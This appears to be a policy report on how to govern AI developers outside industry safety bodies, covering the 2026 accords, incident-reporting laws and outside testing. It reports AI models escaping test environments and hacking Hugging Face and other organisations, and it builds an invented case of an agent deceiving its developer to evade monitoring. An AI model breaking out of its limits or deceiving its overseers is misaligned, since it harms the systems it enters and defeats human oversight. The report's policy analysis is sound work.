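- The organisation must account for at least two-thirds of the volume of production, trade or processing in the area. For producer organisations in fruit and vegetables, 60% is enough.
- A producer organisation must also include more than half of the producers.
- The rules must serve a listed purpose, such as market reporting, environmental protection, food safety or production standards stricter than the law's.
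- The extension lasts for a limited time, and the rules must not harm other businesses or fix prices.

Suppose 200 farmers in a region grow 900,000 tonnes of wheat a year. An organisation of 120 farmers who grow 540,000 tonnes has 60% of the output, which is short of the required two-thirds, or 600,000 tonnes. If ten larger farms join and raise its total to 630,000 tonnes, it has 70%, and the government may extend its rules to the other 70 farmers but does not have to. The test also counts farmers, so that a few large producers cannot write the rules for everyone else. An organisation of the 80 largest farms would fail even with 70% of the output, because it would include only 40% of the farmers.

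Article 165 deals with free riding. Once a government has extended the rules, it can make outsiders who benefit from the organisation's work pay some or all of the members' fees. The charge can cover only the direct costs of that work, so the organisation cannot use it to punish farmers for not joining.

Such levies survived a challenge at the EU's Court of Justice in *Doux Élevage* (2013). The French turkey industry's committee had agreed on a levy to pay for promotion, research and quality assurance, and the government made it compulsory throughout the industry. Two businesses argued that this was state aid, which France should have reported to the Commission. The Court disagreed because the money went from private companies to a private body and the government never controlled it. The judgment removed one legal obstacle to charging outsiders, but the Court did not decide whether the levy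 was fair to them.

An AI body with similar powers could make every developer contribute to a shared incident database or a set of safety tests. If the tests cost €20m a year, an outsider with a tenth of the market might pay up to €2m. The AI Act has no such provision, and developers that refuse the code can still use it as a free guide to the law.

### What would count as output in AI?

AI developers have no unit of output as easy to measure as a weight of wheat. In this invented example, whether the members of one AI association pass the two-thirds test depends on what the government measures.

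| Measure | Members' share | Two-thirds? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from models in the EU | 85% | Yes |
| Text generated on commercial servers | 70% | Yes |
| Computing power used for training | 75% | Yes |
| Models with systemic risk | 60% | No |
| Downloads of open-weight models | 25% | No |

Measuring by revenue would give more weight to companies that charge for access and almost none to those that give their models away. The amount of text generated is closer to actual use, but nobody can count what people generate on their own computers. Downloads are easier to count but are a poorer measure of use, since one copy might serve a million customers and another might sit unused on a student's laptop.

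For a safety norm aimed at frontier developers, training compute is probably the best of these measures. The Act uses a compute threshold to identify models with systemic risk, and providers must notify the Commission when a model crosses it. But compute is becoming a worse guide to danger as developers learn to train capable models with less of it. Counting models would be easy, because the Commission must publish a list of those with systemic risk, but a developer could inflate its share by releasing several versions of the same model.

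Farm law's headcount test would also be useful here. Three or four companies could easily account for two-thirds of all training compute, and a government that relied on that share alone would let them write rules for their smaller competitors. Requiring more than half of the affected developers to belong would make this harder and give the largest companies a reason to write rules that smaller ones could accept.

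## AI developers in 2026: the White House accord, the Paris Call and a planned standards authority

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so a developer that declines a safety pledge there usually has no similar legal duty, except under state laws such as California's SB 53. In autumn 2026, leading developers signed two new pledges, one at the White House and one in Paris, and three of the developers were planning their own standards authority. The table compares the pledges and the planned authority with the Frontier Model Forum, an association four companies founded in 2023.

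| | Frontier Model Forum | White House accord | Paris Call | Planned standards authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | Founders: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceXAI | Ten companies, including Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI; six countries | Planners: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Outside | Developers that do not apply or do not meet the criteria | Microsoft, Cohere, Mistral AI, all Chinese developers | Google, Meta, Nvidia, SpaceXAI; the US and China | At first, Meta and many open-weight developers |
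| How to join | Show frontier capability and a safety record, and pay | Six company leaders signed with the president | Sign; it remains open | Undecided |
| Duties | Fund the Forum and take part in its work | Four layers of controls and audits | Disclose risks, allow some outside testing, be able to shut models down | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors |
| Penalty | None in the criteria | None | None announced | None announced |
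| Treatment of outsiders | They may apply | The text calls on every frontier developer to have controls | They may sign later | Standards might cover them once their models are capable enough |

Fourteen companies signed the accord or the Paris Call, but only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both. Some very capable developers signed neither. The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, and Kahn (2026) describes it in *A FINRA for AI?* as almost equal to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

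### The Forum and the pledges of 2023

The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies that already take safety fairly seriously. Under the criteria on its *Membership* page in September 2024, an applicant had to show that it could build or deploy frontier models at scale. It also had to acknowledge publicly that such models are risky, publish guidelines for dealing with the risks, have a review process that could delay or stop a release, and support the Forum financially for at least three years. A developer that ignores the risks cannot join, so the Forum has no power over the companies its members have most reason to worry about.

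The White House pledges of 2023 were easier to join. Sixteen companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Cohere, had signed by late 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models internally and externally, move towards sharing information, and develop ways to detect AI-generated content. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that shortly before Donald Trump returned to office, only some of the sixteen said explicitly that they would keep their promises. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, which does not mean they had abandoned theirs.

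MIT Technology Review had checked on the pledges that summer and found progress on red-teaming, cybersecurity and watermarks for AI-generated content. It thought companies still had more to do to tell the public what their models could do and to give outsiders a way to report problems. FedScoop was unsure whether the pledges had caused the progress. Companies benefit from good cybersecurity whether or not they have pledged it, so progress there is poor evidence that pledges work.

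### Hassabis's proposal, step by step

On July 14, 2026 the head of Google DeepMind proposed something much stronger. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called for an American standards body similar to FINRA, with federal oversight and mostly industry money. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The plan has five steps:

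1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, and sets thresholds. A model that reaches them is a frontier model, and its developer is a frontier lab.
2. The body encourages frontier labs to follow good practices, such as publishing technical details of their models and vetting key staff.
3. Each lab voluntarily shares a new model for up to 30 days before release. The body tests whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.
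4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the US market.
5. After release, the lab and the body work together on any critical weakness.

The fourth step would bind even developers that have not joined, because their duties would depend on what their models can do. It could apply to frontier models from any country, open or closed, and would exempt everything below the thresholds. But the government would have to impose this step, probably through a new law.

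Hassabis expected the change to follow quickly once the tests worked, although it took 44 years for stockbrokers. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs the safety organisation LawZero, told Fortune that he understood the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted a precise roadmap to a mandatory one.

During the voluntary stage, a lab that takes part could be at a disadvantage. If a new model would earn $2m a day and the review delays it by the full 30 days, the lab could lose up to $60m in sales, and perhaps some customers to a rival that skipped the review. The loss is smaller if the lab would have spent those weeks on its own tests anyway, but a lab that stays out can avoid it altogether.

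Some outsiders could also avoid review as the benchmarks change. Hassabis wants the body to update them regularly as AI improves. If that means raising the thresholds, a model could be exempt even though it is more capable than one the body had tested earlier. For example, if the threshold were a score of 70 in 2026, a model scoring 75 would be reviewed. If the best models scored 95 by 2028 and the threshold had risen to 90, a company could release an open-weight model scoring 85 without review. The body could prevent this for the most dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, by never raising their thresholds.

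Developers would help write the first tests. Hassabis wants the body to develop its own secret tests later, so that nobody can train a model on the questions beforehand.

A condition on the US market would cover foreign companies that want American customers. Kahn suggests it could also influence other countries, just as many drug regulators rely on decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration. But it would not stop a government from building a dangerous model for its own army, and it would be hard to apply to open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

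According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block releases from its first day. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an international forum led by the United States, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would certify both countries and companies. Those that did not comply could lose access to frontier models and markets. Amodei's agency would be the simplest way to bind American firms that have not joined voluntary norms, though Altman's forum might have more influence over foreign firms if enough countries agreed to shut them out.

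### The plan without the government

At first the White House seemed interested. Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that officials were reviewing a similar plan, and Kahn adds that the SEC would have overseen the new body. 李 (2026) reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the plan stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

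On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to open the group, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early 2027.

The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, accredit auditors, and work out how labs should carry out the promises they have already made. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this work, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. The center's director had also resigned in July after about three months.

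The reported plan keeps much of Hassabis's proposal but does not make a test result a condition of selling in the United States, the step that would have bound firms that had not joined. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody had explained what enforcement powers the authority would have.

Meta and many developers of open-weight models were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, partly because the definition of a frontier model was still vague. 李 reports that the authority's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. But without a law, Meta could decline. The authority could publicise the refusal, which might worry some of Meta's corporate customers, but it could not delay a release.

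No reliable report had confirmed by early December 2026 that the authority had opened, so it is best treated as a plan for now. The reliable reports all date from September and describe an organisation still looking for leaders. Candidates for chief executive, chair or scientific adviser included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Sriram Krishnan, who had advised Trump on AI, but the working group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

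### The White House accord

Five days after The Information's report, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's now-preferred name for AI). The accord is two pages long and has four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine. On December 3 the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, according to a White House statement cited by CNA (2026).

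| Layer | What each company promised | Date agreed on December 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
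| External auditor | Have an independent assessor check the controls | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and oversee repairs | Aim to hold a meeting by January 31, 2027 |

The dates are useful because a journalist can ask on January 1 whether Meta has hired an auditor. But the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards they would presumably use. Each company also seems to set its own standards. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common auditor or testing method.

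An auditor under the accord assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but does not have to decide whether they are good enough. A company could keep its promise by testing only for the crudest cyberattacks and hiring an auditor to confirm that it ran those tests properly. Responsible Care's auditors were similarly limited, since they certified only management systems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duty, though it says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. It calls for robust controls at "every company" that trains and deploys frontier models, but only the six signatories made any commitments.

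Nvidia, one of the six, could put pressure on outsiders by refusing to supply developers without an auditor, since its chips run the vast majority of AI systems. It has not promised to do so, and Huang has argued that companies should solve safety problems themselves, without regulation that slows them down. An agreement among the six to deny chips to other developers would also be the kind of boycott that antitrust law treats most harshly.

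### Why did Meta sign?

Shortly before the accord, Meta held that no public or private body should govern AI safety and that each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Zuckerberg then signed a joint safety agreement with his main competitors, which is surprising at first.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's opening principle, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to what Meta had been arguing. Under the accord, Meta writes its own controls and picks its own auditor, and competitors do not see its models before release. The only coordination is a promise to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices, and Meta can attend those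 meetings without accepting what Google or OpenAI suggests.

Signing was also politically convenient. The president was asking for it, and Meta had recently disclosed that one of its models had reached beyond its test environment. Visible self-policing also strengthens the argument that Congress does not need to act. Zuckerberg said the commitments should give people more confidence in the technology, which may be sincere but does not rule out any of these motives.

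Meta signed the accord mainly because it already supported, in principle, what the accord called for. Its signature is therefore weak evidence that it would submit to tests by a body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic run.

### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron held talks on November 9 with about 50 people, many of whom joined by video. Ten companies signed the resulting declaration, along with France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks but that the United States did not sign.

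The Paris Call provides for more openness than the White House accord does. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), evaluators would concentrate on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and on loss of control over AI systems, and signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Developers also promised to give qualified independent experts access for evaluations and to build ways to shut down their systems.

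A public repository could put mild pressure on companies that did not sign. If a bank can compare results for ten developers but finds none for an eleventh, it may ask why. The pressure depends on signatories publishing comparable results and on customers caring about them.

The governments undertook to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. This promise could matter more to firms that have not joined, because any liability laws passed to fulfil it could cover Meta and Moonshot as well as OpenAI. So far it is only an intention, and the six countries behind it do not include the two where most leading developers are based.

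Hugging Face may be the most useful company on the list. It hosts open-weight models from many other developers, so it could ask for a test result before listing a powerful model. No such condition appears in the published accounts of the declaration.

It is hard to conclude much from Meta's absence, because Google did not sign the declaration either, and Google presumably has no general objection to common tests, since it helped to plan an industry standards authority. Both companies could still join.

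The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked teeth, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared risk limits. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports that Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the text but said it would never work without regulators to follow it up. He is probably right about companies that don't already want to comply, though he may be too pessimistic about those that do.

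### Cohere's charge of a cartel

Cohere, a Canadian developer, signed the Paris Call but strongly opposed cooperation among the largest American labs. The day after Amodei's September essay on slowing down, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but questioned "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting", as quoted in CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

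Hassabis's proposal partly addresses this. It exempts models below the frontier, so a start-up with a modest model would have no new costs. Any developer could qualify as a frontier lab by building a good enough model, and open-source developers would be represented on the board. Altman replied more generally that it was good for companies to coordinate so that they had enough time to develop AI safely, and that people became frightened when they suspected some in the industry might not do the right thing.

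Neither reply addresses the period when the rules are being written. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are drafting the plan, and the standards they choose will probably resemble what they already do. Axios points out that they also have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification. A smaller company that reaches the frontier in 2028 would have to pass tests that its largest competitors helped design.

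Cohere competes with the companies it accuses, so it is not a neutral observer. But it signed the Paris Call eight weeks later, which suggests that it does not object to safety commitments as such. Governments convened the Paris talks, and Cohere signed the same text as OpenAI. The standards authority could try something similar by giving smaller developers votes before it adopts its first standard.

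### Can the industry pay for its own referee?

Other critics objected to self-regulation itself. Bill Gates said it was not enough for AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders called for binding international rules in place of voluntary industry standards. Several critics of Hassabis's proposal pointed to FINRA's record. Brad Bennett, a former head of its enforcement department, has said its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. FINRA can also label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on securities lawsuits, counted at least 13 that deserved the label, but found that FINRA had applied it to none in the first year.

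Supporters reply that other forms of regulation may be worse or may not be politically possible. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, usually opposes technology regulation, but he thought an industry body would be better than direct government control of frontier AI. Kahn doubts that FINRA is the right model but suspects it is the closest thing to AI regulation that the Trump administration will accept. Industry funding would also pay for computing power and expert staff that a government agency might struggle to afford.

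Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) made the most detailed criticism in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. They compare labs that pay for their own evaluators to banks that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their products before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit such conflicts of interest by giving public governors a majority on its board, but Nguyen and colleagues note that those governors can develop conflicts too.

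They would divide the work according to who pays for it:

- Only money from outside the industry would fund the definitions of "safe" and "tested".
- AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, so that different evaluators get comparable results.
- Institutions with a record of serving the public would do the evaluations. RAND, for example, could contribute expertise in national security, and the Center for Democracy & Technology could contribute expertise in civil rights.

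This would make it much harder for a lab to influence its own grade, but somebody else would have to pay for the standards. A foundation or Congress might, though the administration had just left the task to the companies.

Evaluators need access to the model as well as independence. At present, labs decide what to show them, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Nguyen and colleagues want contracts that combine several years of funding with guaranteed access, including to models used only inside the lab, so that a lab cannot quietly withdraw either. They also warn that the science of testing is immature. A certificate can go out of date as soon as a developer changes its model, so they would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single version.

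They wrote when the White House was still considering a body supervised by the SEC. The September plan removed that supervision, which makes their worries about independence more serious. The access contracts they propose would also cover only the labs that sign them.

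## Incident reporting by AI developers outside the body

When something goes wrong during an AI developer's own research, the developer usually finds out first, from its logs, and may be the only one that knows. This makes reporting harder than most safety norms to impose on a developer outside the body. Browser makers can catch an issuer that hides a faulty certificate because certificates are public, and an airline cannot easily conceal a crash. But an AI developer that reports nothing may have had no incidents, may not have looked for any, or may be hiding them, and its customers and cloud hosts cannot tell which.

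### Legal duties that do not depend on membership

*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that most jurisdictions had no legal duty to report AI incidents and no standard categories or procedures for reporting them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

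Incident-reporting rules in California, New York and the European Union apply to a developer because of the models it trains and where it offers them, whether or not it has joined an industry association.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Providers of models with systemic risk, normally above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
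| What counts | Death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | The same | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights |
| Time limit | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for signatories of the code |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
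| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) sets a high threshold for reportable events. It defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in property damage, from a single incident. Only its deception clause can cover an event that hurt nobody. In both states, a developer has 24 hours to warn the police or another suitable authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

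Both states require smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but they fine only developers with annual revenue above $500m, counting affiliates. A frontier start-up below that threshold that has joined no association is therefore legally required to report, but faces no fine under these laws if it doesn't.

New York's governor signed the final text of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has already opened its reporting portal and that its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, large developers must also register and pay a share of the new office's costs, which could help New York avoid the funding shortage that hampered the SEC's SECO programme.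 Illinois has a similar law that takes effect at the same time and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

The EU's code of practice sets more precise reporting deadlines than the AI Act. Signatories agree to send a first report within two days if their model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, within five for a serious cybersecurity breach, within ten for a death and within fifteen for other serious harm. Meta and other companies that have not signed must still report without undue delay, but have no fixed deadline. The AI Office would probably use the code's deadlines as a guide when judging whether such a company had reported too slowly.

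Little of this information reaches the public. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and promise anonymised yearly summaries instead. California's first summary is due on January 1, 2027, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* does not yet list one. New York's summaries are due from 2028.

### The escapes of summer 2026

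In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Anthropic then acknowledged that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during security tests. KultureGeek reports that a testing partner, Irregular, had mistakenly given the model real internet access.

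California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's threshold, although an incident-reporting law might be expected to cover such events (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI later asked the state to strengthen the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted developers to be required to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. Monitoring is different from reporting, but requiring it would make it harder for developers to claim they did not know about such incidents.

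The EU's AI Office took a greater interest. Both companies voluntarily gave it documents. It judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to the Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. KultureGeek reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, whether any had affected European companies and how the two developers had changed their risk assessments. The Commission received their answers on November 24.

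Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission's planned investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), the Commission publicly confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this exemption puts the summer's tests outside the AI Office's authority. Bloomberg's sources suggest getting around the exemption by treating the escapes as evidence that the companies had failed to assess risks properly during internal research.

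The Commission's argument has some support in the Act, because Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. The exemption also looks weaker if the model in the test was already on sale. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although legislators probably weren't thinking of an accidental escape when they wrote that limit. A case about poor risk assessment seems easier to make than one about late reporting, since a breach that caused no serious harm may not have been a "serious incident".

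Whatever the Commission decides, other developers will notice that both companies came under investigation after disclosing what had happened. OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret for long, because Hugging Face had noticed it. But a developer whose agent broke into a company less likely to notice might conclude that it was safer not to report it.

### An invented incident at a non-member

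Larkspur, an invented American developer, has annual revenue of $800m. It belongs to no industry body and has not signed the EU's code. It trained its newest model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and offers it in California, New York and the EU. On Monday, March 1, 2027, during a security test, an AI agent built on this model gets into a Dutch delivery company's server and reads some files. An engineer notices that afternoon and stops the test. The delivery company suffers no lasting harm.

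Larkspur's duties depend mainly on whether the agent deceived its own developer.

| | The agent strayed outside the test | The agent also deceived Larkspur to evade its monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| California | No duty to report | Report by March 16 |
| New York | No duty to report | Report by March 4 |
| EU | Unclear; no fixed date | Unclear; no fixed date |

The dates in the last column are based on the assumptions that the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, that Larkspur had not designed the test to provoke the deception, and that Larkspur recognised it on March 1. If its engineers found the evidence in the logs only on March 10, New York's deadline would move to March 13 and California's to March 25. A company therefore gets more time if it reads its logs slowly, although a reporting rule should encourage it to read them promptly.

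In the EU, whether Larkspur had to report the incident depends on what was in the files. If they contained customers' personal data, the AI Office could argue that the incident breached a law protecting fundamental rights. Larkspur would reply that nobody suffered serious harm. If only an earlier version of the model was on sale, it would also argue that the test was exempt research. A signatory of the code would have had to report by March 6 if the breach counted as serious.

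So if the agent merely strayed, Larkspur may well have no duty to tell any authority. It would have had even fewer duties in December 2026, because New York's law was not yet in force. The public would then depend on someone else to reveal the incident.

The delivery company is the most likely source. It may see an unfamiliar login, but it might take the intruder for an ordinary criminal and never connect the login with Larkspur. If the agent read personal data, EU data-protection law normally requires the company to tell the authorities within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company could also use California's portal, which accepts confidential reports from members of the public, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But the state must review developers' reports and may ignore the public's. The delivery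 company might also prefer to keep quiet about its poor security, especially if Larkspur offers to pay for repairs.

Larkspur's cloud host could link the suspicious traffic to a customer's account, which the victim usually can't do. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require the host to report anything, and the host has commercial reasons to protect a large customer's privacy. If Larkspur runs the test on its own computers, no outside host will have a record.

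An employee could also reveal the incident, but might be taking a considerable risk. SB 53 protects staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A harmless break-in may meet neither condition. The protection covers disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues, but not to journalists or a private standards body. Other California laws protect some employees who report illegal conduct, so an engineer at Larkspur would need a lawyer to find out whether she was protected.

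Outside testers are in a weaker position. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended legal safe harbours for them as well as protection for whistleblowers. But SB 53 does not protect evaluation companies from retaliation, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out. If Larkspur had hired a testing firm, that firm might know everything about the incident but have good reason not to disclose it.

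### What outsiders can send and receive

Voluntary sharing could cover incidents that the law misses. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. Members and outsiders can still choose to warn each other about problems, but a company that has not joined has no right to see what the members exchange. An outsider such as Larkspur could therefore repeat a mistake that several of its competitors had already made and discussed.

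Some reporting channels are more open. In 2024 MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, began accepting reports of AI incidents from anyone. It promised to remove identifying details and to consider letting people who sent reports join the group that received the data. The planners of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI had not announced whether non-members could use its reporting system.

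After the Hugging Face breach, the state legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws asked leading developers to negotiate a voluntary safety pact with independent verification. They said they did not see the pact as a replacement for government action, but expected the technology to move faster than governments could.

### Designing a system for firms that have not joined

The simplest option is to let anyone report without becoming a member, as IATA does with its incident exchange. Developers could then no longer cite non-membership as a reason not to report, and a victim or employee could file a report even if the developer would rather not. But someone would have to check that the reports are true. If checking one takes two days of an engineer's time, 500 reports a year would occupy four or five full-time engineers, whose salaries the members would presumably pay.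 Competitors could also submit exaggerated complaints about each other. The most likely failure is that the system would receive many reports of minor faults and very few of embarrassing ones.

Protection from publicity would help with that. Suppose Larkspur must report an incident under SB 53. A proper investigation and report would cost it $1m. Publicity after an honest report would cost it $5m in lost contracts, and exposure after a cover-up would cost it $10m plus a $1m fine.

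If reports are public, reporting an incident costs Larkspur $6m. Hiding it costs $11m if somebody else reveals it, so reporting is cheaper on average only if the chance of exposure is above 55%. If reports are confidential, reporting costs $1m, plus another $5m if the incident comes out anyway, so it is cheaper on average once the chance of exposure passes about 17%. With public reports, tripling the fine to $3m would lower the threshold only from 55% to 46%.

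The figures are invented, but they show why confidentiality can matter more than a moderate fine. Confidentiality harms customers, who cannot avoid a careless developer if they never hear about its incidents. A body could reduce that harm by publishing a description of what went wrong without naming the company, although with so few leading developers in the industry, readers might guess which one it was.

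A private body has limited power to protect developers from liability. It can promise not to punish a developer that reports promptly, but it cannot waive a government fine or stop a court from ordering the body to hand over a report. American pilots get stronger protection because their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), agreed to it. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA will usually not impose a fine or suspension, though the programme excludes crimes and accidents. Legislators could give AI developers something similar, but a broad version would let a company file a quick report mainly to escape paying its victims. A safer law would keep the report itself out of court but let victims prove the same facts from logs and witnesses.

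Another possibility is reciprocity, in which only firms that contribute reports can read those of other firms. If nine developers each contribute two reports a year, a tenth that contributes two can read eighteen in return. The reward grows as more firms take part.

Reciprocity can also keep warnings from the firms that need them most. If a member finds a fault in widely used testing software and Larkspur has not earned access to the warning, the people Larkspur's systems could harm remain at risk. The body should therefore send urgent warnings to everyone and reserve only detailed analysis for contributors. It would also need a rule for small firms that have had no incidents, which could perhaps submit a description of how they looked for incidents instead. Without such a rule, a company could submit something trivial each year to keep its access. If the body includes most leading developers,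 it should let any developer contribute on equal terms to reduce the antitrust risk.

Small firms could have a lighter tier, with a one-page form and more time to investigate, so that a company with 30 employees wouldn't have to stop engineering work to write a long report. But a small firm can have a dangerous model, particularly if it publishes the weights, and according to SB 53's preamble, smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks. It makes more sense to reduce a small firm's paperwork than to weaken its duty to report. The scheme could require every developer to send a short warning within 72 hours of a serious incident, but give small firms an extra month and free technical help for the full analysis. Even then, few firms might join, as happened with IATA's lighter assessment for small airlines.

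Finally, several bodies could accept the same form. If Larkspur's incident involved deception, Larkspur might have to report it to New York within three days, to California within fifteen and perhaps to Brussels. A shared form would save work and make incidents easier to compare. Firms would have to file it by the shortest deadline, so the first version would often be incomplete.

California and New York can each accept compliance with a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict as their own, though New York would also require a copy of the report. The standard can be a law or a guidance document. A federal agency could therefore publish an industry body's form as guidance, and the states could recognise it. A developer that chose to comply this way would break state law if it failed to follow the guidance, even though the federal government had never made it compulsory.

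Sharing a single form would not settle what counts as a reportable incident. New York could accept Larkspur's form and still have no right to demand one when an agent enters another company's server without permission but deceives no one. Larkspur's lawyers would also write each report with its harshest reader in mind. If they expect the AI Office to use it as evidence for a fine, it may contain little that engineers at other companies can learn from.

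## Evaluation standards for AI developers outside the body

A developer can keep an incident private, but it cannot easily stop outsiders from testing a model it has released. A standards body can therefore apply its tests to the models of firms that never agreed to them, although it is much harder to ensure that a bad result has consequences for those firms.

### What outsiders can test

What testers can learn depends on their access to the model.

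| Access | What testers can do | What they still cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | Run the exact model on their own machines, repeat every test, and retrain it to see what it does without safeguards | Filters on the developer's own service; unreleased models |
| Paid access only | Test the product that customers use, filters included | What the model could do if it did not refuse; unreleased models |
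| The developer's cooperation | Test before release, with filters switched off | Whatever the developer chooses not to show |

Testers who download a model's weights can also keep their questions private. A developer that sells access to its model can see the questions, could train its next model on them, and can close the tester's account or change the model between tests.

The largest gap for every outside tester is the period before a model's release. A developer may use a model in its own research for months before selling it, and during that time testers cannot download it or buy access to it. The pre-release review that Hassabis proposed would cover part of this period, but only for labs that hand over their models.

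### Testing Chinese models without permission

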